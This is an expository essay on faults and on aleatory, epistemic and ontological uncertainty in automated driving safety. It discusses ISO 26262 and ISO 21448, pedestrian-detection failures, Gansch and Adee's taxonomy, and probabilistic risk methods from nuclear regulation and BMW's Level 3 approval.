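# Aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty in dependable automated systems, and the means of handling each

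## Faults, failures and missing knowledge in automated systems

Dependability is the ability of a system to deliver service that its users can justifiably trust. It includes several properties that engineers also specify separately, namely reliability (service continues), availability (service is ready when needed), safety (no catastrophe for users or surroundings), integrity (nothing alters the system improperly) and maintainability (people can repair and modify it). The vocabulary goes back to a committee that two professional groups for fault-tolerant computing formed in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) presents the version that writers on automated vehicles now dispute, and sets out the threats to dependability and the means of achieving it. It also gives a second, more practical definition, that a dependable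 system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, so a system can fail occasionally and still count as dependable.

### From fault to failure

A system's function is what people intend it to do, and is usually described in a functional specification. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, because someone has to decide how far back to trace the causes.

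Suppose a programmer writes a wrong comparison into a brake controller's software, in a routine that runs only at very low temperatures. The mistake is a fault, and it lies dormant through the summer. When the routine runs on the first cold morning, the fault becomes active and produces a wrong number in memory, which is an error. The program may overwrite the number before using it, in which case nobody notices. If the number reaches the brake command instead, the controller fails. For the car as a whole, this failure is a fault in one component, and the same sequence can begin again at the level of the car.

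Avižienis and colleagues grouped the countermeasures into four means. Prevention keeps faults out of the system, for example through a strongly typed programming language, whose compiler rejects many kinds of mistake. Removal reduces the number and severity of the faults that get in anyway, commonly through testing, diagnosis and correction. With tolerance, designers accept that some faults will remain and try to keep them from causing failure. For example, three computers can calculate the same command and a voter can pass on the majority result, so that one broken computer does no harm. Forecasting estimates how many faults are present, how many will occur and what effects they will have. An analyst may draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it, and use the components' failure rates to calculate how often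 the event should occur.

All four work better the more the engineers know about the possible faults. This is clearest for tolerance, because the faults a design can tolerate depend on what its designers assumed about them. Three identical computers protect against hardware breakdowns that occur independently. They do not protect against a bug in the program that all three run, which is a common cause, a single condition that makes several supposedly independent channels fail together. Designers who foresee this problem can commission separately written programs, but those who don't will overestimate how well the system is protected.

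### A missed pedestrian and no broken part

Suppose a car has a forward-facing camera and software that detects pedestrians in the image. When the software reports a person in the car's path, the car brakes. One evening a woman crosses the road, but the software does not report her and the car does not brake. Investigators find that the camera and processor work and that the program is running exactly as its developers released it. The software also achieved the detection rate that the written requirements call for on an agreed set of tests. So no part has broken, and the car has violated no written requirement.

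The 2004 taxonomy covers this case. Avižienis and colleagues defined failure relative to a system's function, not its specification, so a service that complies with its specification can still fail, in which case the fault lies in the specification. But they added that people may recognise such a failure only after it has happened, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable". This describes the accident fairly but gives little help in preventing it, because testers cannot test for an omission they do not know about.

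In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), Gansch and Adee, of Bosch corporate research, argue that nobody can feasibly write a complete functional specification for a complex automated vehicle, or check the implemented behaviour for every deviation from one. They attribute the resulting gaps to a lack of knowledge, which they treat as a threat to dependability in its own right.

Cars already on sale show the pattern. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, varied the street lighting and the pedestrian's clothing in tests of three 2023 models, which Automotive Dive identified as the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where Kidd and Spivey work, reported in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that clothing that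 makes people stand out to human drivers may make them invisible to automatic braking. The institute's president called on some carmakers to "tweak" their systems, which means changing the design rather than repairing a broken part. Three models are a small sample, and the effect is not uniform. The motoring organisation AAA, as AASHTO Journal reported, found that high-visibility clothing at night sometimes improved avoidance and sometimes led to a complete loss of detection. Automatic braking still prevents crashes despite these gaps. IIHS had earlier found that it cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, and in AAA's tests the share of night-time impacts avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025.

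### Why the data belong to the specification

Detectors of this sort are often learned components, meaning that developers fitted their behaviour to data by machine learning instead of programming it. People collect many thousands of images and mark the pedestrians in them. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters of a network until its outputs agree closely with the marks. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, and probably nobody could. ISO/PAS 8800, a document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), treats this as the defining property of an AI model, which produces its inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge".

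The requirement may read "detect pedestrians", but in practice the training examples determine who counts as one. If the images contain hardly any people in wheelchairs, or if the labellers overlooked people sitting on the kerb, the detector may miss such people. Decisions about labels, class proportions and how much of the possible input the images cover therefore partly define what the system should do, as a written specification does for ordinary software. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, regard these dataset questions as specific to learned systems. They add that a network may have so many interacting parameters that engineers cannot follow how it arrives at an output, and that a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal.

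Nolte and colleagues see the open context of public roads as the root cause of trouble for automated driving in general, with learned components adding their own problems. In an open context, developers cannot foresee every situation the car will meet. A detector made entirely of hand-written rules would have the same problem, because its programmers would also have overlooked some situations.

### Two standards for two sources of harm

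The car industry splits this subject between two standards. One of them, ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. These include random hardware failures, such as a sensor that stops working, and systematic failures, such as a software bug. The part on safety management expressly excludes the systems' nominal performance, which is how well they do their job when they work as designed.

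ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO 26262 leaves out. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", a limit of the specification or of performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. ISO (2022) illustrates the first kind with an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, and the second with a sensor's limited range. The introduction singles out functions that use machine learning as especially exposed to these insufficiencies.

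A functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only when a specific condition in a scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. In the pedestrian detector, the insufficiency is the camera's poor handling of strong contrast, and the triggering condition is low sun shining into the lens. Together they make the person disappear from the detector's output. If no other sensor compensates, the car drives on and causes harm unless the driver or the pedestrian reacts in time.

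A functional insufficiency and the condition that triggers it look very much like a dormant fault and the input that activates it, and ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. It treats them separately because they need different remedies. Engineers applying ISO 26262 assume the intended function is safe and look for departures from it, while those applying ISO 21448 must ask whether the intended function is itself good enough. ISO is revising both standards. It had a second working draft of the ISO 26262 vocabulary by March 2026 and began studying a working draft of the next ISO 21448 in July 2026.

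Glare is also a suspected problem on the road. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Tesla's partial driving automation, sold as FSD. NHTSA listed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. When it later upgraded the investigation, it listed nine. The agency described the problem as a failure to detect that poor visibility had degraded the system and to warn the driver. The suspected weakness is therefore partly in the function that should detect when the cameras' view is degraded. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more material in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

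### Known and unknown scenarios

An automated system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which its makers designed it to operate. Only full automation, the highest recognised level, has an unlimited domain. Stated limits still have to be enforced during use. If a manual excludes low sun, for example, the driver or the car has to notice the sun and stop using the function. ISO counts switching a system on outside its domain as misuse, and expects developers to deal with misuse they could reasonably foresee.

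Within the domain, ISO 21448 sorts scenarios, meaning short sequences of traffic events, by two criteria: whether the developers know of them, and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number the resulting areas from 1 to 4. Applied to the pedestrian detector, they might look like this:

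| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight against a plain background. | Area 4: someone crosses carrying a canoe. Nobody thought of it, but the detector would report the person anyway. |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: a person crosses with low sun behind them. The team has listed the case and measured the misses. | Area 3: a person crosses at night in reflective clothing. The detector would miss them, and nobody has tried it. |

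The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. The columns describe what the developers know and the rows describe how the car behaves, so progress in one direction need not bring progress in the other. When a tester first tries the reflective jacket, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2, but the car becomes safer only when somebody changes the design or restricts its use.

Engineers can write test cases for known hazardous scenarios, but they have to explore to find unknown ones. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) list real-world driving and long-term fleet tests among the methods the standard recommends, in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. The developers then have to argue that the residual risk, which remains after all protective measures, meets a criterion they set beforehand. After release, they must keep monitoring the vehicles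 in the field, partly to learn whether their estimate of that risk was right.

### Three kinds of uncertainty, and the quarrels about them

Gansch and Adee distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that the developers of the detector face. Aleatory uncertainty is variation that the chosen probabilistic model treats as chance and that more data will not reduce within that model, such as whether low sun will shine into the lens at the next crossing. How often the detector misses a person in such glare is epistemic uncertainty if the team knows that its estimate is rough and could improve it with more test drives. Ontological uncertainty is the possibility that the model omits something relevant, for instance because nobody put on the list of objects a type of electric scooter whose windscreen half hides the rider.

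Not everyone accepts this division into three kinds. Gansch and Adee justify ontological uncertainty as a third kind because it needs different countermeasures, but they acknowledge that earlier work used only two and that the line between epistemic and ontological uncertainty blurs. The reflective jacket example shows why it blurs. With the same street and car, a team whose model included a poor estimate of clothing's effect learned from the test that a number was wrong, while a team that had never considered clothing learned that its model lacked a variable. Other researchers are less concerned with the number of kinds than with how far any of them weakens the argument that a system is safe.

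A machine may be unable to tell the three kinds of uncertainty apart while it is running. An image may be hard to classify because the light is bad, because the training data held few such cases, or because the object belongs to no class the developers defined. Slowing down may be the right response to all three, but developers need a signal that separates them to know whether to buy a better camera, collect more images or rethink the list of classes.

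The sharpest practical disagreement is about which means work against ontological uncertainty. Gansch and Adee call tolerance necessary for coping with unforeseen scenarios, but they also write that it can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because designers can build into a car only the knowledge they have. They expect more from removal during use, which means monitoring the fleet and correcting the design when something unforeseen happens. Other road users would be exposed to these unforeseen events, so much depends on how much restriction, analysis and redundancy can achieve before the cars are on the road.

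## The case for three kinds of uncertainty, each with its own means

Gansch and Adee first presented their taxonomy in 2020, at the Design, Automation and Test in Europe conference. They start from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and treat the company that develops an automated car as the controller of a system made up of the car and the roads and traffic around it. The company observes this system through domain analysis, the study of where the car will drive and what it will meet there, and influences it by building and deploying the car. It then uses prototypes and reports from the field to assess the results, and repeats the cycle.

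A company acts on what its people believe about the car and the road. Gansch and Adee call these beliefs models, whether they exist only in an engineer's head or in documents such as diagrams and fault trees. They trace uncertainty to models that are inaccurate or wrong.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Gansch and Adee cite a theorem from Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, to show that a controller needs a model. They take the theorem to cover every good regulator, but Conant and Ashby proved a narrower result than their title claims. In their set-up, a system produces events, a regulator responds, and the event and response together determine an outcome. Regulation is successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this variation by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome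 z. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

Suppose a brake controller has to stop a car at a line, on wet or dry roads. On a wet road, two brake settings might both stop the car exactly at the line, so a controller that picks between them at random does as well as any other. If one setting stopped the car a metre too late, the random choice would spread the outcomes and raise their entropy, and the controller would no longer be optimal. An optimal controller can therefore mix only responses that lead to the same outcome, so its designer can keep just one response for each state of the road. The result is a fixed function from events to responses, which makes the simplest optimal regulator a "model" in Conant and Ashby's sense. They accept that other regulators can be equally successful without being models, though these are needlessly complex, and *A "good regulator theorem"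 for embodied agents* (2025) repeats the point against looser readings of the theorem.

The theorem gives the taxonomy rather weak support. A function from road states to brake settings is much less than what developers mean by a model of traffic. The proof also takes the set of possible events and their probabilities as given, whereas the developers' list of events may be incomplete. But Gansch and Adee need only the modest premise that developers who choose a design by predicting its effects will choose badly if their predictions are wrong.

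One of Conant and Ashby's remarks does apply to cars, namely that when the statistics of a system change slowly, the best regulator needs a model that changes with them. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), a doctoral thesis that develops the taxonomy further, gives the example of electric scooters, which were not part of road traffic a decade earlier. A model that was complete then would be incomplete now, even if nobody had made a mistake.

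### Two planets and two models

Gansch and Adee take their account of what a model is from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. A modeller encodes the relevant properties of a physical system in symbols, draws conclusions by the model's rules, and decodes them into predictions about the system. The model is useful to the extent that its inferences correspond to cause and effect in the system. In a fault tree, for instance, an engineer encodes a failed sensor as a basic event and uses logic gates to represent how its effects spread.

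Gansch and Adee illustrate this with a universe that contains only two planets, each with its mass spread so evenly that one can treat it as a point. One model consists of Newton's laws. The planets attract each other with a force G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Given both positions and velocities at one moment, the equations yield every later position. Another model ignores forces. An observer repeatedly records the planets' positions and works out from the frequencies the probability of finding a planet in a given region.

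Both models are valid, for different purposes. Gansch and Adee would use Newton's laws to calculate a satellite's trajectory and the frequencies to predict the chance of a meteor impact. They conclude that determinism and probability are properties of the model and not only of the system, except where physics sets a limit, as in quantum mechanics.

This is why they call aleatory uncertainty irreducible only "for a given choice of a probabilistic model". The planet's position at the next observation is a matter of chance under the frequency model but certain under Newton's laws.

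Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge that the modeller is aware of, including an inexact encoding of the physical system. If the planets are lumpy, for example, Newton's laws still hold, but a calculation that treats each planet as a point mass is slightly off. Adding up the attraction over the whole of each body would be more accurate, but it requires knowing how the mass is distributed. The frequency model also has epistemic uncertainty, because the observed frequencies may differ from the true probabilities. If an observer looks at 100 random moments and finds the planet in some region 20 times, the estimated probability is 0.2, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04. With 10,000 observations and the same observed frequency, the standard error is 0.004. The estimate is then ten times as precise, but the planet's position at the next observation is just as random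 as before.

Gansch and Adee define ontological uncertainty as "complete ignorance in the model of a relevant aspect of the system". For example, two planets depart from their predicted paths because an unsuspected third planet has come near. Both models are then wrong, and the modeller has to rebuild them with three bodies. No calculation from the old records would have given a warning. The 10,000 observations still yield a standard error of 0.004, although the estimate may be far from the truth.

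Fauriat (2026) says in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, a review from the French atomic energy commission, that statistical practice in general has this limitation. What lies outside a model's specification "does not appear as wider error bars; it does not appear at all". Fauriat adds that a safety factor, such as designing a structure for 1.5 times the expected load, protects against the kinds of failure the engineers listed but may do nothing against others.

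### Measuring surprise

As a rule of thumb for telling epistemic from ontological uncertainty, Gansch and Adee ask whether the model's accuracy or its correctness is in doubt. They also point to the surprise people feel when the system does something new, and propose conditional entropy as its mathematical expression. Conditional entropy is the average amount of information, in bits, that someone still lacks about a system S after consulting the model M:

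H(S | M) = −Σ p(s, m) log₂ p(s | m)

Here s runs over the states of the system and m over the states of the model. Gansch and Adee do not calculate an example, but one can be made from their planets. If the orbit consists of four regions and the planet is equally likely to be in each, the frequency model leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, while Newton's laws with exact starting values leave none. Those 2 bits are chance variation, so conditional entropy rises with aleatory uncertainty as well, and a developer cannot tell from a single value which kind is present. Calculating it also requires a probability for every state of the system, including any that nobody has thought of.

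The surprise of a single event, −log₂ p, separates the cases better. An event has about 10 bits of surprise if the model assigns it a probability of one in a thousand, and infinite surprise if the model assigns it zero probability. But surprise can be calculated only after the event, and only if somebody notices it. If the detector's software reports an unfamiliar vehicle as an ordinary car, nothing in its output looks surprising.

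### Matching the kinds to the means

Gansch and Adee carry over the four means from the older work on faults and give examples of each. They say less about which means suits which kind of uncertainty. Applied to the pedestrian detector, the full grid might look like this, with "stated" where they make the match themselves and "inferred" where it only follows from their definitions:

| | Aleatory | Epistemic | Ontological |
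|---|---|---|---|
| **Prevention** | Inferred: do not drive in the hours of low sun, so that chance glare cannot occur. | Inferred: choose a camera whose behaviour engineers already know well. | Inferred: keep to a fenced route with few kinds of road user. |
| **Removal** | Inferred: change the model, and predict glare from the sun's position instead of leaving it to chance. | Stated: collect more observations and refine the existing perception model. | Stated: widen the domain analysis, extend the model and watch the fleet for new events. |
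| **Tolerance** | Inferred: let camera and radar views overlap, so that one covers a chance miss by the other. | Stated: use a network that outputs its own epistemic uncertainty. | Inferred: brake for any solid obstacle, whatever its class. Gansch and Adee expect little from tolerance here. |
| **Forecasting** | Inferred: calculate the expected number of misses from the measured frequency of glare. | Inferred: put an interval around the estimated miss rate. | Stated as an aim: argue before release that ontological uncertainty is low enough. Inferred as a method: record how often test drives still turn up new objects. |

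Eight of the twelve cells are inferences. Under prevention, for example, Gansch and Adee list a restricted operational design domain, simple architectures that are unlikely to produce unexpected interactions, and parts with well-known behaviour, but they do not assign any of these to one kind. They do rank the means, giving prevention priority because it makes further measures unnecessary. They say removal should expose weaknesses while the design can still be changed. They expect prevention and removal to fall short on public roads, so they also require tolerance.

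Most measures in the grid depend on identification, the analysis that finds an uncertainty and establishes its kind. Identification is not a fifth means, because finding a gap does not close it. A team can exclude low sun from the design domain only after someone has found that it is a problem. However, some restrictions, such as a fenced route or a lower speed limit, also reduce the harm from things that nobody has identified. Gansch and Adee place safety analysis under removal, and they use a small Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to show how an analyst could represent all three kinds of uncertainty together.

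### Why a missing variable calls for a different remedy

The best argument for a third kind of uncertainty is practical, because it has to be handled by different means. More test drives can settle how often the detector misses pedestrians in glare, but counting cases the model already includes will not add the ones it lacks. Adee's example is Volvo's system for detecting large animals, which failed on kangaroos in Australia because they move so irregularly. More recordings of the animals the system already handled would have made its developers more confident about those animals but taught them nothing about kangaroos. Somebody had to study the Australian road and extend the system. How often the extended system misses a kangaroo was then an epistemic question, which more recordings could answer.

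A team that treats every uncertainty as a shortage of data may therefore spend its money on the wrong thing. This seems a good reason to keep the kinds apart in planning, but the two remedies, more data and a changed model, overlap. In Gansch and Adee's example, the remedy for the lumpy planets includes a new calculation, so epistemic uncertainty can also require a changed model. Data can also reveal what a model lacks. Adee ran hypothesis tests on labelled scenes from a vehicle detector that used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The tests pointed to traffic density as a triggering condition missing from the experts' model, and Adee added it. The cases differ in whether the modellers know what is missing. They knew which quantity they lacked for the lumpy planets, but had to discover that they lacked one before they could account for the third planet.

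The boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty blurs because Gansch and Adee's definitions test both whether the modeller is aware of a gap and whether the model includes the relevant aspect of the world. The two tests usually agree, but they can conflict, as when a developer knows that the model contains no animals. The gap is epistemic by the first test because the developer knows about it, and ontological by the second because the model omits a relevant aspect of the road. Adee's thesis has the same overlap, since it includes missing model elements as a possible form of epistemic uncertainty. For planning, the awareness test is probably more useful, because a team that knows it left out animals can go and film some.

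Their two statements about tolerance, that it is necessary and that it hardly helps against ontological uncertainty, are also compatible if we distinguish unforeseen scenarios from unforeseen elements. Perhaps nobody imagined a cyclist towing a sofa in heavy rain, but the model may still contain cyclists, bulky loads and rain, and a second sensor or a cautious response to a doubtful image may be enough to handle the situation. The claim that tolerance hardly helps would then apply only to elements that the model lacks.

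Even there, Gansch and Adee may be too pessimistic. A radar can detect an object for which the camera's software has no class. Its designers needed to know only that solid things reflect radio waves, and did not have to foresee that particular object. Experiments would be needed to show how many unforeseen cases such general knowledge can cover, and Gansch and Adee report none.

Fauriat raises a deeper difficulty with forecasting. Any formal procedure for checking whether a model is adequate covers a finite list of things, so the procedure's own adequacy is also in doubt. Gansch and Adee's Bayesian network assigns an "unknown" object a probability of 0.1. By Fauriat's argument, this number is another assumption within the model, not a measurement of what the model omits. Including an "unknown" entry may still be useful, because the team must then decide how the car should behave when it meets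 an unknown object. Fauriat mostly recommends working practices, such as adversarial review and pre-mortem analysis, in which a team imagines that the project has failed and looks for the reasons.

### Earlier divisions and present use

Gansch and Adee cite earlier work from structural safety that distinguishes only two kinds of uncertainty. Policy analysts, however, had long treated ignorance as a separate category. According to Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz had already divided inadequate information into inexactness, unreliability and the "border with ignorance".

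Walker and colleagues, writing for analysts who advise governments, described three dimensions of uncertainty rather than three kinds. Location is where in a model the uncertainty arises, such as its structure, inputs or parameters. Level ranges from complete determinism through statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty (a range of possible outcomes without probabilities) and recognised ignorance to total ignorance. Nature is either lack of knowledge or inherent variability. The uncertainty about the unsuspected third planet is located in the model's structure, its level is total ignorance, and its nature is lack of knowledge. The uncertainty about the lumpy planets has the same nature. So the difference between epistemic and ontological uncertainty, which Gansch and Adee treat as one of kind, is one of level in Walker and colleagues' scheme.

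Walker and colleagues also linked the level of uncertainty to ways of planning. Captain Cook could chart a course around the world years in advance, whereas Lewis and Clark, exploring the American West, had to expect forks in the road without knowing where they would come. They argued that very uncertain situations require robust plans, which work in many circumstances, or adaptive plans, which people can easily change. The close counterparts of these plans in engineering are tolerance and removal during use.

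In *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006) objected that the scheme does not relate its classes to methods for evaluating uncertainty, and that unrecognised ignorance does not belong on the same scale as degrees of confidence. Both objections favour a scheme like Gansch and Adee's, which has a separate third kind and lists means for dealing with it. But they also warned that classification can hide interactions, because the effects of different uncertainties do not simply add up. This warning also applies to the grid of kinds and means. When an unfamiliar vehicle appears in low sun, the glare occurs by chance, its effect on detection is poorly measured, and the vehicle is missing from the model. A remedy for any one of these problems may fail because of the other two.

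The word "ontological" has also caused confusion. Walker and colleagues recorded it as a name for inherent variability, almost the opposite of Gansch and Adee's meaning, yet Fauriat cites Walker and colleagues as a source for the third kind. The older sense is still in use. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026), which deals with software that combines several language models, uses "ontological uncertainty" for uncertainty that remains "even with complete information". In a 2004 Santa Fe Institute working paper on innovation, Lane and Maxfield divide uncertainty into "truth", "semantic" and ontological kinds. Engineering X's *Beyond the boundaries* instead uses "situational uncertainty" for unknown or unimagined information beyond the perceived boundary of a system.

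Gansch and Adee's scheme still has a limited following. Adee used it to analyse the safety of the intended functionality, and Fauriat's three categories correspond closely to it. Many others working on automated systems keep two types. *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, builds on Walker and colleagues and treats unawareness as a degree of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Khan, Beena and colleagues surveyed 186 studies of machines in which software controls physical processes. They find the traditional pair, aleatory and epistemic, useful but too coarse for the many ways researchers discuss uncertainty, so they classify uncertainty by its source, such as the environment, the model or the safety specification. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes even the distinction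 between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty as helpful but "not crucial", because probability theory can quantify both and combine them in a single estimate of risk.

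## The case for two kinds and a single probability calculus

Engineers who calculate the reliability of buildings and nuclear plants have mostly managed with just two kinds of uncertainty, aleatory and epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. Uncertainty about low sun is therefore aleatory for a team that treats it as random, but becomes largely epistemic if the team decides to predict it.

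Gansch and Adee also make the kind of uncertainty depend on the chosen model, but they differ from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen over variables that the model lacks. Refining a model can mean adding a variable, so by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition a missing variable is an epistemic uncertainty, and a third kind seems unnecessary. Oddly, though, the definition makes this uncertainty epistemic only once somebody thinks of the variable. If nobody suspects that clothing affects a pedestrian detector, nobody sees a way to reduce the uncertainty it causes, and the modeller will attribute the scatter in the detection rate to chance.

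The two kinds also occur together, as in the frequency model of the planets. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li describes engineers as "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality".

Some analysts therefore doubt that even two kinds are necessary. Reviewers for the National Academies, assessing guidance on earthquake hazards, asked how much users need the separation to make decisions, since the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on which models the analysts select. PNNL, a US national laboratory, reports a similar view from nuclear safety, that ambiguity between the two kinds is unimportant if it does not affect the insights that matter for a decision. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen keep the two apart mainly because of a case in which the ambiguity does affect those insights.

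### When shared ignorance makes failures dependent

Suppose a car has two identical relays and loses its brakes only if both fail. The engineers consider the supplier's batch equally likely to be good, with each relay failing 1% of the time, or poor, with each failing 9% of the time. On average a relay fails 5% of the time. If they multiply 0.05 by 0.05, they get a probability of 0.0025 that both fail.

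This is too low, because both relays come from the same batch. In a good batch both fail with probability 0.0001, and in a poor one with probability 0.0081, so the average is 0.0041. Neither relay physically affects the other, but when one fails, the engineers have reason to think the batch is poor, and the probability that the other fails rises from 5% to 8.2%.

In general, if X is the uncertain failure probability that both parts share, the probability that both fail is

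E(X²) = E(X)² + Var(X)

where E is the average and Var the variance. Simple multiplication leaves out the variance, which measures how little the engineers know about X. If they knew that every relay failed exactly 5% of the time, the variance would be zero and the multiplication correct. An analyst who treats shared ignorance as separate chance in each part will therefore overestimate the benefit of having two.

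The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires analysts to watch for this effect, which it calls the state-of-knowledge correlation. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains it for probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), the large models of fault trees and accident sequences that analysts use to estimate how often a reactor core would be damaged. In its example, two motor-operated valves each fail to open an average of 1.5 times per 1,000 demands. Multiplying the two averages gives 2.3 failures of both valves per million demands, but the correct figure is 6.0, or 2.7 times as many. Multiplying also understates the variance of the result by a factor of about 50.

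A reactor model contains so many combinations of failures that analysts discard those below a cut-off frequency. If the error makes them underestimate a combination's frequency, they may wrongly leave it out of the total. The error is simple to correct in a computer simulation. In each run, the program draws one failure rate and uses it for every valve whose rate the analysts estimated from the same data.

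### What to do about scenarios nobody listed

*On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes a risk analysis as a list of scenarios that answers three questions: what can happen, how likely each scenario is, and what damage it would cause. Kaplan kept these questions in later work. Because critics can always object that such a list is missing something, Kaplan and Garrick added a final entry for all scenarios not otherwise on it. The list is then complete by definition, and the analysts have to argue about how much probability to give the last entry. One piece of evidence about that probability is that no such scenario has happened so far.

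The NRC also stays within two kinds, but divides the epistemic kind further. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in the model, and model uncertainty concerns the choice between credible ways of representing something. Completeness uncertainty concerns contributors to risk that the model leaves out, whether the analysts know of them or not. Drouin and colleagues recommend a different treatment for each:

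| Uncertainty | Example from a nuclear plant | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Parameter** | The failure rate of a pump that has rarely failed | Put a probability distribution on the rate and carry it through the calculation. |
| **Model** | The behaviour of a coolant pump's seals when cooling stops | Repeat the calculation with other credible assumptions, or adopt a model that experts widely accept. |
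| **Completeness, known gap** | No analysis of earthquakes, or of accidents during shutdown | Extend the model, or show that even the worst credible outcome would add little risk. |
| **Completeness, unknown gap** | A failure mechanism that nobody has recognised | Use methods outside the calculation, such as safety margins. |

Nuclear regulation also relies on defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that one failure does not release radioactivity. Drouin and colleagues mention it when discussing the deterministic analyses that accompany a PRA, in which engineers check the plant against predefined accidents without assigning probabilities. The NRC has wanted PRA to support defence in depth since a 1995 policy statement. In August 2026, the NRC's web page still listed the 2017 guidance as the latest revision.

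Kaplan and Garrick would give the unlisted scenarios a probability, whereas Drouin and colleagues leave the unknown ones out of the calculation and deal with them by other means. Drouin and colleagues describe a lack of completeness as an expression of the model's limited scope rather than an uncertainty in itself. The last row of the table is very close to what Gansch and Adee call ontological uncertainty, and it has its own treatment, as they would want. So on this point the NRC's two kinds differ from Gansch and Adee's three mostly in name.

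### Three sensors and 1,000 pedestrians

Moritz Werling of BMW, with Rainer Faller, Wolfgang Betz and Daniel Straub, brought this tradition to cars. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system and got it approved. At Level 3 the driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. BMW's system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The numbers in the paper's examples are illustrative.

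The framework is a way to avoid what German engineers call the approval trap. In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) calculated that proving a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours by test driving alone would take at least 2 billion hours of driving. Werling and colleagues instead propose testing the parts of the system and calculating the risk of the whole.

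In the introductory example, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect the person. The team records 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, in which the camera misses no one, the radar misses one person and the lidar misses two. The uncertainty about whether a sensor will miss the next pedestrian is aleatory, while the uncertainty about p, the sensor's probability of a miss, is epistemic.

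The obvious estimate of p is the number of misses k divided by the number of encounters n. For the sensor with no misses this gives zero, which is far too confident. Werling and colleagues instead begin by treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the probability of k misses in n encounters is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Bayes' rule weights each value of p by how well it predicts the data, so the same expression gives the shape of the distribution of p after the test. Its mean is

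∫ pᵏ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp ÷ ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For whole numbers a and b, ∫ pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ dp = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, so the mean equals

[(k + 1)! (n − k)! / (n + 2)!] ÷ [k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!] = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

This is also the probability that the sensor will miss the next pedestrian. It averages the chance of a miss over all the values of p that the team still considers possible, so it combines both kinds of uncertainty in one number. This is why Werling and colleagues call telling the kinds apart "not crucial".

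The three means are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the person. If they miss people independently of each other, the probability of this is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = (2 + 3 + 6)/1002² − 12/1002³ ≈ 0.000011

or about 1.1 in 100,000. The subtraction is there because each of the three products includes the case in which all three sensors miss, which should count only once. A team that treated the car as a black box and saw no failures in n encounters would estimate 1/(n + 2). To reach the same figure it would need about 91,000 encounters, which Werling and colleagues round to 100,000, or 100 times as many.

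The saving depends on the sensors' misses being independent, which they may not be. Probability theory can also represent dependent misses, and Berk and colleagues model them with a correlation coefficient. However, they list the size of the dependence between different sensor technologies as an unsolved problem.

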